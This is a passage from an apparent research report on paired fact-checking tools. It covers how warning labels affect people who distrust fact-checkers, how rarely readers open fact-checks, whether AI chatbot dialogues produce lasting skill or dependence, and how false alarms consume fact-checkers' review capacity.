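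The choice of fact-checking organisation may also matter less than designers expect. MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) reports that Republican-leaning participants trusted fact-checkers less, whether the fact-checkers leaned left or right. *Increasing Demand for Fact-Checking* (Graham and Porter, 2025) found that fact-checkers' partisan reputation had little effect on people's willingness to read their work. Adding a conservative fact-checker to the archive might be fair, but these results give little reason to expect that more conservatives would open the archive's articles.

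### How labels work on people who distrust fact-checkers

Cameron Martel and David Rand, then both at MIT, ran the largest test of whether distrust of fact-checkers cancels the effect of their labels. They first asked 1,000 social media users eight questions about trust in fact-checkers, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). Trust fell steadily as people leaned further right. Republicans who knew more about news, reasoned more analytically and had better web skills were even more distrustful, so this distrust doesn't look like ignorance that a media literacy lesson would fix.

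Martel and Rand then ran 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans. Ten asked people how accurate headlines were, and eleven asked whether they would share them. Each participant saw between 12 and 36 headlines, some true and some false, with some favouring each party. Half saw warning labels, similar to Facebook's, on most of the false headlines, and the rest saw no labels.

The labels reduced belief in the labelled false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%. These are relative reductions, so if 40% of people believed a headline without a label, about 29% would believe it with one. *Fact checks work* (Reynolds, 2024) separates two low-trust groups that summaries of the research tend to merge. Belief fell by around 20% among the quarter of participants who trusted fact-checkers least, and by 12.9% among those with a trust score of zero. Willingness to share fell by 16.7% at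 the lowest level of trust. Martel and Rand found no sign that labels backfired with anyone.

They offer five explanations for why people would heed a warning from a source they claim to distrust:

- A person can accept that one particular headline is false and remain sceptical of fact-checkers in general.
- Sharing something that carries a "false" label could damage a person's reputation.
- Some Republicans may express distrust mainly to show loyalty to their party, whose leaders criticise fact-checkers.
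- People may respect fact-checkers' skill but object to their choice of headlines.
- The warning may prompt people to look harder at the headline and notice other signs that it is false.

The results partly fit the reputation explanation. Among all participants, belief fell slightly more than sharing, but among the most distrustful, sharing fell more. This comparison is loose because different people took part in the accuracy and sharing experiments. Concern about being seen to share falsehoods also can't fully explain why belief fell among the distrustful.

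If the label mostly prompts people to look harder, a paired tool's technique flag might have some of the same effect, and the fact-check would add less. If people doubt how fact-checkers choose their subjects, a tool that shows why they picked a claim could gain some trust. Martel and Rand's experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities. Because their labels were always right, the results also don't show how distrustful readers would treat a mistaken one. Nor do they show whether labels improved discernment, since the percentages cover only false headlines.

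A much smaller experiment in Singapore also suggests that a verdict can affect people more than their opinion of its source does. In *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?* (Chua and Han, 2026), 139 people rated four health posts, then rated one of the false posts again with a red warning that an AI model had marked it fake. About half were told that the model came from the United States, and the rest that it came from China. The post's perceived credibility fell from 4.32 to 1.54 on a five-point scale, while the model's country changed the size of the fall by only about 0.32 points. That difference partly reflected how credible people found each model. The overall fall is probably exaggerated, because no group rated the post twice without a warning and the warning's bright red triangle made it fairly clear what answer the researchers expected.

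### How many readers open a fact-check

In all of these label experiments, participants could see the verdict without clicking. A linked flag or retrieved fact-check may require a click, and there is little published data on how often people click fact-check links or how long they spend reading. Platforms hold most of the data. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026), Martel said he saw no corporate will to invest heavily in such measures. University teams seldom have enough regular users to produce useful logs.

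The best evidence comes from web browsing records. In *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues surveyed a sample of Americans and recorded the pages they visited around the 2020 and 2022 elections. A language model identified articles about election fraud. During the 2020 period, 55% of Joe Biden's supporters and 44% of Trump's visited at least one such article, but only 9% and 4% visited a fact-check about fraud. Among supporters who read anything on the subject, that is roughly one in six for Biden and one in eleven for Trump. In 2022, 1 to 2% of each side visited a fact-check.

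In 2020, 1% of participants made 64% of all visits to fact-checks, and in 2022, 1% made all of them. The records include links that people opened from social media but not the posts they saw there, so they leave out any warning labels on those posts.

Self-reports suggest wider exposure to fact-checks. In *Misinformation, believability, and vaccine acceptance over 40 countries*, 48.6% of respondents said they had seen a fact-check of the most widespread Covid-19 rumour, which was about drugs. For most other rumours, the figure was at most 25%. On average, fewer than half of the people who had seen a rumour had also seen its fact-check. But the survey counted any official source that confirmed or denied a rumour as a fact-check, and memory is less reliable than a browsing record.

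Wikipedia offers a rough idea of how often people follow a reference on a page they are already reading. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020) examined a month of visits to the English edition and found that the rate of reference clicks per page load was 0.29% (0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobiles). Readers hovered over a footnote on 1.4% of page loads, almost five times as often as they clicked a reference.

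A flag gives readers a reason to doubt a sentence, which Wikipedia readers usually lack, so links beside flags should get more clicks than Wikipedia's. But a designer would need evidence to expect most readers to click. The hovering figure is also a reason to show the fact-checkers' finding as soon as the pointer reaches the flag. Phone users can't hover, so for them the finding could appear under the sentence.

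Low opening rates limit what even a good fact-check can do. Suppose a share *p* of readers opens it, the whole experience changes their beliefs by *r*, and the visible flag or link changes everyone else's beliefs by *s*. The average effect is then

*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *s*

In another experiment by Lavigne and colleagues, described below, a fact-check improved discernment by 0.19 standard deviations among people who were shown it. If 9% of readers opened such a fact-check and the link had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 0.017. A trial would need about 54,000 people per group to detect that, compared with about 435 if everyone read the fact-check. If the visible text alone had an effect of 0.1 on people who didn't open the link, the average would rise to 0.108, and most of it would come from those people.

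*Fact-checking works* (2024), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, cites Meta's figure that at least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who are about to share a post decide not to when they see a warning that fact-checkers have found it false. Unlike most experiments, this measures real behaviour on a large scale. But it has no comparison group, and people also abandon shares for other reasons, including the inconvenience of one more click.

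In a French experiment, 302 participants said they wanted to share two false statements on Facebook, but only 82 clicked the share button. When a second screen asked those 82 to confirm, about three-quarters gave up, leaving 21 who went ahead. The share who gave up was about the same whether or not they had seen a fact-check. Meta's 53% would therefore be convincing evidence for the fact-checkers' warning only if far fewer people turned back at a neutral confirmation screen.

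### Who chooses to look

People who open fact-checks differ from people who don't, and researchers have found several differences that don't fit into a single profile.

In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues showed 1,417 Germans AI-generated answers to questions about the 2024 European elections and asked which they would verify. Participants were more likely to want to check answers they doubted. Neither disclaimers urging them to verify nor cited sources increased checking. Highly credible sources reduced it, even among people who didn't especially trust those sources.

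This could be sensible, since people have less reason to check a reputable source. But in a paired tool, a respected organisation's name beside a flag may make readers less likely to open the fact-check. They would then rely on whatever the tool shows on the page, even if the software has matched the fact-check to the wrong claim.

Yazan (2026) studied people who could use both a chatbot and ordinary web search. Whether they verified an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some checked everything, and others trusted the chatbot by default. People who used web search to check answers did not tend to be more accurate. People who consulted additional AI sources did, but this is a correlation, and careful people may simply be more likely to do so.

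Political views affect whether people see fact-checks in ordinary browsing. In Lavigne and colleagues' data, 3.8% of people who denied that Biden was the rightful winner in 2020 visited a fact-check about fraud, compared with 7.9% of those who accepted it. Martel and Rand's measure of trust in fact-checkers also predicted who would choose to see warning labels. Browser extensions work only for people who install them, so the users of a paired tool will probably include few of the people who most distrust fact-checkers. A trial of existing users therefore can't show how well the tool would work for the general public.

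It may be possible to increase demand for fact-checks. Graham and Porter found that appeals to civic duty, social pressure and very small payments each made people more willing to read fact-checks, including those initially least willing and those most likely to consume misinformation. A tool could easily include an appeal to civic duty, but payments would be harder to justify outside an experiment.

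### Offering a fact-check and imposing one

The French experiment gives the most direct comparison between showing people a fact-check and offering them one. Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (2020), in *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, recruited 2,537 French Facebook users of voting age just before the 2019 European elections. Everyone saw two false statements by leaders of the far-right party Rassemblement National. One was that 87% of French laws come from European directives, and the other was that the European Union wants to attract 50 million immigrants by 2050. A third of participants then saw a fact-check compiled from media sources, a third could choose whether to see it, and a third were not offered it.

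| | No fact-check | Fact-check shown | Fact-check offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they wanted to share the statements | 14.7% | 10.2% | 10.8% |
| Clicked the Facebook share button | 4.6% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

In the French study, offering the fact-check seemed to work as well as imposing it, although only 39% of people accepted the offer. Those who opened it were more likely to share the false statements than those who didn't, and DeVerna and colleagues saw much the same pattern when participants could choose whether to open an AI verdict. In the French study, this was because people who were keener to share the statements in the first place were also keener to open the fact-check, rather than because the fact-check had backfired.

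Henry and colleagues used the group with no fact-check to predict how likely each person was to share, based on characteristics such as sex, voting history and reasons for using social media. People who opened the fact-check shared 39% less than predicted, and those who left it closed shared 60% less. They concluded that simply knowing a fact-check existed had put people off sharing.

The conclusion is plausible but rests on small numbers. Only about 21 people in the group offered the fact-check clicked the share button, and the two percentages divide those 21 between people who opened it and people who didn't. The difference in sharing between offering the fact-check and showing it to everyone has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, which is large when the rates are about 2.5%. The offer could therefore be noticeably worse or better. The experiment measured sharing, so people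 who didn't open the fact-check may have believed the statements as much as before and only been more hesitant to post them.

Keen sharers in France were willing to open the fact-check, but in the browsing data, people who doubted Biden's victory seldom visited fact-checks. A likely reason for the difference is that the French fact-check was one click away from the claim, while people browsing normally had to come across one or look for it. If so, putting the fact-check beside the claim, as a paired tool does, might reach people who would never visit a fact-checking site.

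*Chat but Verify*, a later American experiment, tested ways of prompting people to verify what a chatbot tells them. Liao and Sundar randomly assigned 477 people to a health assistant that was either highly conversational or less so. The assistant also had either a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button that people had to press to continue, an optional button, or no verification feature. Each person submitted one question from a prepared set and got a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy.

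McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that nearly half of participants verified the answer when they had the choice. People found a more conversational assistant more credible, even when its answer was absurd. The icon alone didn't help, and trust fell only among people who pressed a button to check.

Part of that fall may have occurred because people who were already suspicious were more likely to press the optional button, as in Knor and colleagues' study. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone had to press it. But every answer was false, so a feature that made people distrust any answer would have looked just as useful. With about 120 people per version, the experiment could also miss differences between versions smaller than about 0.36 standard deviations.

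The icon failed, whereas in the French study a fact-check that people hadn't opened appeared to reduce sharing. This may be because the two notices conveyed different things. The icon warned that the information might be wrong, much like the general notice about ChatGPT's mistakes that had no effect in Spearing and colleagues' first experiment. The French offer told people that someone had checked these particular statements. A paired tool may therefore work better with the notice "Fact-checkers have examined this claim" than with "This may be inaccurate".

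But such a notice could mislead when the fact-checkers found the claim to be true, because readers could easily take the existence of a fact-check as a sign of falsehood. The French experiment couldn't reveal this mistake because both of its statements were false. The notice should include the finding. For the nitrate sentence, this could be "Fact-checkers: nitrate rose by a fifth, not threefold", with the organisation's name, the date and the link.

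### Signs that readers take a fact-check seriously

The best sign that readers took a fact-check seriously is that their beliefs move towards the evidence, which includes believing a claim more when fact-checkers confirm it. Opening a fact-check isn't enough to show this, since people also open one out of curiosity or to argue with it. A fall in belief isn't enough either, because a label can cause that without anyone reading the reasons.

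In a January 2021 experiment, Lavigne and colleagues randomly assigned a national sample of Americans either to read a shortened Associated Press article that debunked five of Trump's claims about election fraud or to a control group. Participants then rated four false and four true statements about the election on a four-point scale. Reading the article lowered belief in the false statements by 0.20 points and raised belief in the true ones by 0.12, whereas general scepticism would have lowered both.

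The true statements included specific facts, such as that observers from both parties were in the room during Philadelphia's count, so readers seem to have taken in more than a verdict. Discernment improved among Republicans, Trump supporters and people inclined to believe conspiracy theories. That supports Martel and Rand's finding that distrust doesn't make people immune to corrections, but in both cases participants were shown the corrections and didn't have to seek them out.

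| Study | Could people avoid the verdict or fact-check? | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Martel and Rand | No, the label was beside the headline | Accuracy ratings or willingness to share |
| Chua and Han | No | Credibility of one false post, before and after |
| Hegemann | They could ignore the label in a simulated feed | Reactions, reposts and comments |
| Lavigne and colleagues, experiment | No | Belief in true and false statements |
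| Lavigne and colleagues, browsing data | Yes | Pages visited |
| Henry and colleagues | Yes in one group, no in another | Clicks to open and clicks to share |
| Liao and Sundar | Yes with the optional button, no with the compulsory one | Whether people verified and how credible they found the answer |
| DeVerna and colleagues | Yes for AI verdicts in one group, no for the human fact-checks | Belief or willingness to share |

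Most studies that measured belief in true and false statements showed readers the correction without letting them choose whether to see it, while most studies that gave people that choice measured other outcomes. A team can combine the two approaches by randomly assigning readers to four versions of the same flagged article: one with only the flag, one that adds a notice that fact-checkers have examined the claim, one that adds a link to the fact-check, and one that prints the finding beside the flag. Comparing the notice with the flag alone measures the effect of knowing that a fact-check exists. Comparing the link with the notice measures the added effect of being able to read it.

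The team should compare everyone assigned to each version, whether or not they opened the link. Dividing the average effect by the share of people who opened the fact-check gives the effect of reading it only if the link has no effect on people who leave it closed. In the French experiment, offering the fact-check reduced sharing by 2.1 points, and dividing that by the 39% who opened it gives 5.4 points. Showing the fact-check to everyone reduced sharing by only 2.0 points. Openers may have been keener to share in the first place, so their sharing could drop more, but some of the 5.4 points probably reflects reduced sharing among people who never read the fact-check.

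Three further checks would show whether readers are responding to the content. The team could write two fact-checks for an invented town, one finding that nitrate had tripled and the other that it had risen by a fifth, and randomly assign readers to see one of them behind the same flag. If belief in the claim fell equally in both groups, readers would be reacting to the fact-check's presence and ignoring its finding. Asking readers a few minutes later how much nitrate rose and who measured it would show whether they had read the fact-check. The team could also attach a fact-check about the next town's water to some articles and count how many readers notice, since claim matching will make that mistake in real use. Few may notice, judging by how readily He and colleagues' participants followed a mistaken chatbot. Participants who see false or mismatched findings need a full explanation at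 the end.

Once the tool is live, its logs should record how often a fact-check link appears on screen, how often users open it, how long the page stays open and how clicks are spread among users. The team also has to choose in advance what to divide the clicks by. On Wikipedia, the desktop click rate was 0.56% over all page loads but 1.1% when every page counted equally, because rarely visited pages often have high rates by chance. A few enthusiasts can similarly distort a paired tool's figures, so the share of users who ever open a fact-check is more informative than total clicks.

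## What remains when the tool is taken away

People who use a paired tool still meet claims without it, in conversation, on television or on a phone that doesn't run the extension. They may still remember what the tool corrected, such as that nitrate rose by a fifth. They may have learned from it to judge new claims better unaided. Or they may have come to depend on it, and judge new claims worse unaided than if they had never used it. A person can remember the corrections and still be dependent, so a team that retests only the claims its tool corrected could miss the dependence.

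### A month with a chatbot

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed the same people for four weeks to look for both skill and dependence. They recruited 105 American and British adults on Prolific, and 67 completed sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4 after 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks.

In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed each item with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged it again. Finally, they judged four new items without help. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, searched Google for the headline, checked the picture for signs of AI generation and argued for the right answer. The researchers had removed the six of their 55 original items that the system got wrong, so the chatbot was more reliable than a real tool would be.

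Accuracy on the discussed items rose by 21.3 percentage points on average. Participants who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right one kept it in 99%. Seeing the items a second time may explain some of the gain, but probably not much.

By contrast, accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points between week 0 and week 4, a statistically significant drop. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items barely changed, so participants were accepting more fakes rather than becoming more sceptical in general. Rani and colleagues suggest that once people trusted the AI to do the checking, they stopped scrutinising suspicious items themselves.

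Accuracy fell less on the items at the start of each session, which participants judged two weeks after last using the chatbot. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, which could be chance. A lasting loss of ability should have lowered accuracy both on these items and on those judged straight after using the chatbot. The researchers think that short-lived dependence or tiredness caused part of the larger drop on the later items, and that people partly recovered between sessions.

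The researchers could not test this, because every participant had the chatbot. People doing the same task for the third time may try less hard, and a comparison group judging the same items without the chatbot would have shown how much of the drop came from boredom. The study also split only 49 items across the three sessions, so a harder batch of fakes at the end could have produced the same pattern. With 67 people and four new items each, the figure for each session rests on fewer than 270 judgements.

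The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot harmed people's judgement, but better evidence that it taught them little. The margin of error for the start-of-session change runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, which all but rules out a useful improvement. In an earlier test by the same team, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 80 people went from about 60% accuracy to 90% with the AI, then back to 60% on new items without it. The Zurich team's flags also had no detectable benefit once readers lost the tool.

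Participants were poor judges of what they had learned. The researchers classed 27% of the 67 as moving from scepticism to confidence in the AI. These people often said it had taught them to spot false information, but the group's scores showed no such improvement. They classed another 21% as increasingly dependent. These categories are loose, since one person, who described being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories, appears as an example of both growing dependence and growing scepticism towards the AI.

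The way the chatbot talked may affect how well people spot fakes afterwards. A language model sorted the conversations by strategy, and participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions did somewhat better afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), though slightly worse during the conversation. Those whose chatbot asked how confident they were did worse afterwards (−0.42). The researchers examined 21 strategies, so a few such correlations would turn up by chance, and the chatbot was also reacting to what each person wrote. Still, a tool that asks "What would you need to know to check this?" before it shows a finding would be easy to build and to test against one that doesn't.

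### How long a corrected belief lasts

Corrections to beliefs about a single claim can last much longer. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports two main experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, then had a three-round conversation of about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to refute that evidence. A control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic.

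In the first experiment, with 774 people, belief fell 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale in the treatment group than in the control group. The researchers asked again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

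The conversations also weakened belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed. Two months later, participants' belief in the other theories they had believed at the start was still 5.3 points lower than in the control group. All of these theories were false, so general scepticism could explain the drop. However, the AI did not significantly lower belief among the roughly 1% of participants who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. This is slight evidence against that explanation, but the group was very small.

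Results on new events are mixed. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people discussed a recent event with a large language model. In the first, 472 Americans with conspiratorial views discussed the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump within days of it. In the second, 1,042 discussed the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The conversations lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat. Compared with a static list of the known facts, they lowered it by 5.6 points in the first experiment and 6.5 in the second.

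After a second attempt on Trump two months later, people who had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth. That experiment was not preregistered. In the preregistered follow-up to the Kirk experiment, about a month later, the conversations had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a new attack on a church in Michigan, but they lowered general conspiracy beliefs by 3.3 points, which was only just significant.

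Ordinary fact-checks seem to fade within weeks. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers surveyed about 2,400 Americans and 3,100 people in Britain several times. In the second survey, half the participants read four fact-checks of false claims, such as that antibiotics cure Covid-19, and the other half read unrelated articles. The fact-checks reduced the perceived accuracy of the false claims by about 30% in the United States and 45% in Britain. By the next survey, the researchers could no longer detect any effect, and they could rule out effects larger than 0.08 standard deviations in the United States and 0.18 in Britain. Some participants read the fact-checks in both surveys, but the first reading didn't make the second more effective.

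Shorter follow-ups are more encouraging. Fazio, Hong and Pillai (2023), in *Combatting rumors around the French election*, found that reading a fact-check still lowered belief in the rumour a week later, among both French and American participants. *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively* reports that several corrections still reduced belief in a myth about body temperature after a week, but the results for a second myth were ambiguous. A trial with only a one-week follow-up could therefore find a benefit that disappears a few weeks later.

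Nobody has shown why the effects of the conspiracy dialogues lasted when those of the pandemic fact-checks did not. The dialogues had a far larger initial effect, took several minutes of active effort and answered the participants' own reasons. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) narrows down what produces the initial effect. In two experiments with 2,193 people, the effect survived when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the AI's answers or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

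These results suggest that a well-chosen written fact-check could have much of the effect of a conversation. The researchers measured belief immediately afterwards, so it's unclear whether the effect would last. A published fact-check also addresses the most common reasons for believing a claim, which may not be the reader's reasons.

Fading matters less while the tool is installed, because the tool can show the fact-check again whenever the claim reappears, but it still matters when the reader hears the claim elsewhere. In experiments by Fazio and colleagues, participants forgot many of the details in the fact-checks, but practice at recalling them reduced forgetting over the following week. A tool could offer similar practice by asking a reader the next day how much nitrate had risen, and then showing the answer.

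### Teaching readers the techniques

A fact-check deals with one claim, so teaching a skill directly might be a better way to make it carry over. Berger, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in a randomised survey experiment, reported in *Debunking fake news on social media*. They found that fact-checks mainly affected the specific false items they addressed, while a brief media literacy lesson helped people tell false from correct information more generally. The lesson's benefit was still present two weeks later.

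*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, published in October 2026, tested a lesson closer to what technique flags teach. The researchers randomly assigned 749 American adults to five groups. Two groups read about 13 types of persuasion strategy, including how common each is in false claims and which tend to appear together, and practised spotting them in three claims with feedback. One of these groups also read a reminder that a strategy describes how someone communicates a claim, not whether it is true. Of the other three groups, one read only the reminder, one read a short prompt to think about accuracy, and one read nothing.

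Everyone then rated the believability of 20 claims they had not seen in the lesson, on a scale from 1 to 7. Seven of the claims were true, and the other 13 were false and written by an AI.

| What participants read first | Average rating of true claims | Average rating of false claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.08 | 3.03 | 2.05 |
| Reminder only | 5.08 | 3.12 | 1.96 |
| Accuracy prompt | 5.09 | 2.92 | 2.17 |
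| Strategies | 5.09 | 2.94 | 2.15 |
| Strategies and reminder | 5.08 | 2.80 | 2.28 |

The full lesson increased the gap by 0.23 points compared with no intervention, which could be chance. The gain was 0.42 points for claims on topics that participants said they hadn't known about, and 0.04 points for claims on familiar topics. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, but participants rated their familiarity after the lesson, so the lesson could have influenced their ratings. Belief in true claims was virtually identical in all five groups, so the lesson doesn't seem to have made participants more sceptical in general.

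Participants given the full lesson took a median of 33 minutes to finish the study, compared with 26 for those who read nothing. Dropout was 15% among people assigned to the two strategy lessons and 8% in the other groups, and those who stayed may have been more motivated. The researchers estimated that, after allowing for dropout, the gain could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.43 points. Dropout therefore can't explain the whole gain, although the usual uncertainty from a small sample still applies.

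Participants had no tool while they rated the claims, so any gain came from their own skill. But the ratings took place in the same sitting, with no follow-up, and the researchers leave open how long the skill would last. The reminder is the easiest part for a designer to borrow, since it would take only one line beside each technique flag. Its separate benefit in people was too small to detect, but when the researchers taught the strategies without it to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model's ratings of true claims fell and its discernment on claims it knew nothing about halved.

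### A test that separates the three effects

Each of these experiments leaves out something that a test of lasting effects needs.

| Study | Items at the final test | Delay | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rani and colleagues, month-long study | New, real and fake | Two weeks between sessions | None |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 dialogues | The same theory and other false theories | Two months | Yes |
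| Pandemic fact-checks | The same false claims and others, some true | Weeks | Yes |
| *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* | New, true and false | None | Yes |

A team can combine the missing parts in one trial. It randomly assigns people to use the paired tool for a month or to read the same articles without it, then switches the tool off and waits several weeks. Everyone then rates one set of claims that the tool corrected, such as the claim about nitrate, and another set of new claims, both true and false, that it never covered.

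The difference between the groups on the old claims shows whether corrected beliefs have lasted. On the new claims, a higher score for the tool group indicates that it learned a skill, and a lower score indicates that it came to depend on the tool. If the tool group's accuracy on new claims falls from 70% to 60% during the trial while the other group's falls from 70% to 61%, the tool accounts for only one of the ten points, and boredom or harder claims probably account for the rest. If the other group stays at 70%, the tool accounts for all ten.

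The comparison group should attend the same sessions and judge the same number of claims, so that both groups get equally tired and practised. The team should draw each person's claims for every session at random from the same pool, which prevents a difficult batch from landing in the last one. It should also report results for true and false claims separately, as in a shorter trial.

Results also depend on when people are tested. Testing them right after they use the tool measures how they cope in the next few minutes, and testing them weeks later measures what they have kept. A team that has the resources should do both, since the two gave very different results in the month-long chatbot study. Once the tool is live, the team could also ask volunteers to give it up for a randomly chosen fortnight, and compare their unaided judgements before and after the break with those of users who kept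 it.

People drop out of long trials, so the team has to recruit more than it needs for the final test. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 390 people per group at that test. If only 64% remain, as in the month-long study, the team must start with about 610 per group. If 86% remain, as in the conspiracy experiment, about 450 are enough. The team should also check whether more people leave one group than the other, and repeat the analysis assuming that everyone who left went back to their original beliefs.

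## Running a paired system: false alarms, review capacity and delay

In most of the trials described so far, researchers picked the posts and had the right fact-check ready. A team running a live system has to find doubtful posts among thousands of ordinary ones, decide which deserve a fact-checker's time, and publish the findings while people are still reading the posts. Some false posts get through at every step.

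### From a post to a published finding

Suppose users of a social network start repeating the sentence about nitrate in tap water. A detector, usually a text classifier or a language model, scores each new post and flags those above a threshold. The software ranks the flagged posts by public interest, urgency, possible harm and whether anyone could verify the claim. Claim matching compares each post with the archive of fact-checks. If the archive holds the finding that nitrate rose by a fifth, the system can attach it straight away. Posts without a match go to fact-checkers, who investigate and publish a finding. The system then attaches the finding to the post and any copies it finds.

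Published F1 scores, such as 41.8 out of 100 for the technique classifier and about 84 for Aletheia, don't show how many true posts a detector would flag in a feed where almost everything is true. In DeVerna and colleagues' trial, GPT-3.5 had a false-alarm rate of 20%.

In a 2025 preprint that Glauser describes, researchers compared the judgements of two AI chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, with Community Notes on X. The chatbots mostly agreed with the notes but judged 21 to 28% of the posts that notes called misleading to be true. Used as detectors, they would have missed those posts. Some notes are wrong, however, so the chatbots may have been right in some of these cases. The figure covers only posts that notes called misleading, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

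Claim matching is more accurate, at least in competitions. SemEval-2025 Task 7 was a research contest on finding fact-checks for social media posts. The best systems included the right fact-check in their first ten suggestions for more than nine in ten posts when the post and the fact-check were in the same language, and for more than eight in ten when the languages could differ. A fact-checker can scan ten suggestions in seconds, but a tool that shows readers a single fact-check has to rank the right one first. The contest also used only posts that had a matching fact-check, whereas most posts in a real feed have none. Software that always returns its closest match would attach the wrong fact-check to those posts.

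The same mistake can happen when a system applies a finding to copies of a post. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, the company's software looks for identical or nearly identical posts within the same app, and the users who rate notes then vote on whether the note belongs on them. The vote helps keep notes off irrelevant posts, but it takes time. The search also does not cover Instagram copies of a Facebook post.

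### Ten thousand posts

Such a system loses most of its value to false alarms, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Of 10,000 posts in a day, 200 (2%) are false. The detector correctly flags 180 of the false posts (90%) and wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 true ones (5%), so only 27% of its 670 flags are right.

The detector is right about 94.9% of all posts, which sounds impressive until one notices that software that never flagged anything would be right about 98%. The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common false posts are:

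share of flags that are right = *r* × *b* ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Here *b* is the share of posts that are false, *r* the share of false posts the detector catches, and *f* the share of true posts it wrongly flags. With the same detector, 8% of flags are correct if one post in 200 is false, 67% if one in ten is, and 95% if half are. Many test sets are half false, so a developer can accurately report 95% for a tool whose flags will be mostly wrong where false posts are rare.

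Suppose fact-checkers can do 40 checks a day. If they pick flagged posts at random, they confirm about 11 false posts (40 × 180 ÷ 670) and spend the other 29 checks on true ones. If each check also covers four copies of the post, about 54 of the 200 false posts get a fact-check. This assumes that true posts have copies too, and that the software groups copies before checking starts, so that no two checks go to the same claim.

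| | Flags | Flags that are right | False posts confirmed directly | False posts reached, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 670 | 27% | 11 | 54 |
| Detector catches every false post | 690 | 29% | 12 | 58 |
| Detector wrongly flags 1% of true posts instead of 5% | 278 | 65% | 26 | 129 |
| Fact-checkers do 80 checks instead of 40 | 670 | 27% | 21 | 107 |
| Each check covers nine copies instead of four | 670 | 27% | 11 | 107 |

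Human review capacity limits the result, and false alarms use up most of that capacity. Catching the 20 false posts that the detector missed would add only four to the total, because the fact-checkers already have far more flags than they can handle. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would help more than doubling the staff would. Good claim matching also helps, because it removes every flag that already has a fact-check from the queue.

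Choosing flags at random is also a poor way to use forty checks. The example counts every post equally, but a false post with a million views matters more than one with ten. Checking the most-viewed flagged posts first could cover a much larger share of the views than of the posts.

The team also has to decide what readers see while a post waits in the queue. Showing every flag immediately would put a warning on 490 true posts and 180 false ones, and participants in Lu and colleagues' study followed wrong predictions as well as right ones. The team could avoid this harm by showing only flags that a fact-checker has confirmed, but most false posts would then go unmarked.

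### What readers make of unmarked posts

A system that marks only a few posts can make the unmarked ones look more credible, which is known as the implied truth effect. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues demonstrated it in 2020 in online experiments with Americans. Participants who saw warnings on some false headlines were more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings than participants who saw no warnings. The researchers found the same pattern for sharing in a further experiment. Marking some true headlines as verified removed the effect.

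An unmarked post is slightly less likely to be false than a post chosen at random. In the example, a random post has a 2% chance of being false. After the system marks 54 false posts, 146 remain among the 9,946 unmarked ones, so the chance falls to about 1.5%, though a reader who takes a missing mark as clearance treats it as zero.

Even a small error of this kind can cancel the benefit for false posts. If a mark lowers belief in a marked false post by 10 points, the gain across the 200 false posts disappears once belief in the unmarked ones rises by 3.7 points (54 × 10 ÷ 146). If the system marked only 11 false posts, a rise of 0.6 points would cancel the gain. The rise would also apply to true posts, which far outnumber the false ones, so a trial has to measure belief in unmarked posts of both kinds.

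The system can partly remedy this, with little extra work, by also publishing the checks that find a post true. In the example, these are 29 of the 40 daily checks. Publishing them would stop readers from treating every fact-check as a sign of falsehood, and would supply the verified marks that removed the effect in Pennycook's experiment.

### The shrinking supply of fact-checks

According to Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026), the British fact-checking charity published more than 750 fact-checks and related pieces in 2025, or about two a day. Producing forty checks a day would take roughly twenty organisations working at that rate.

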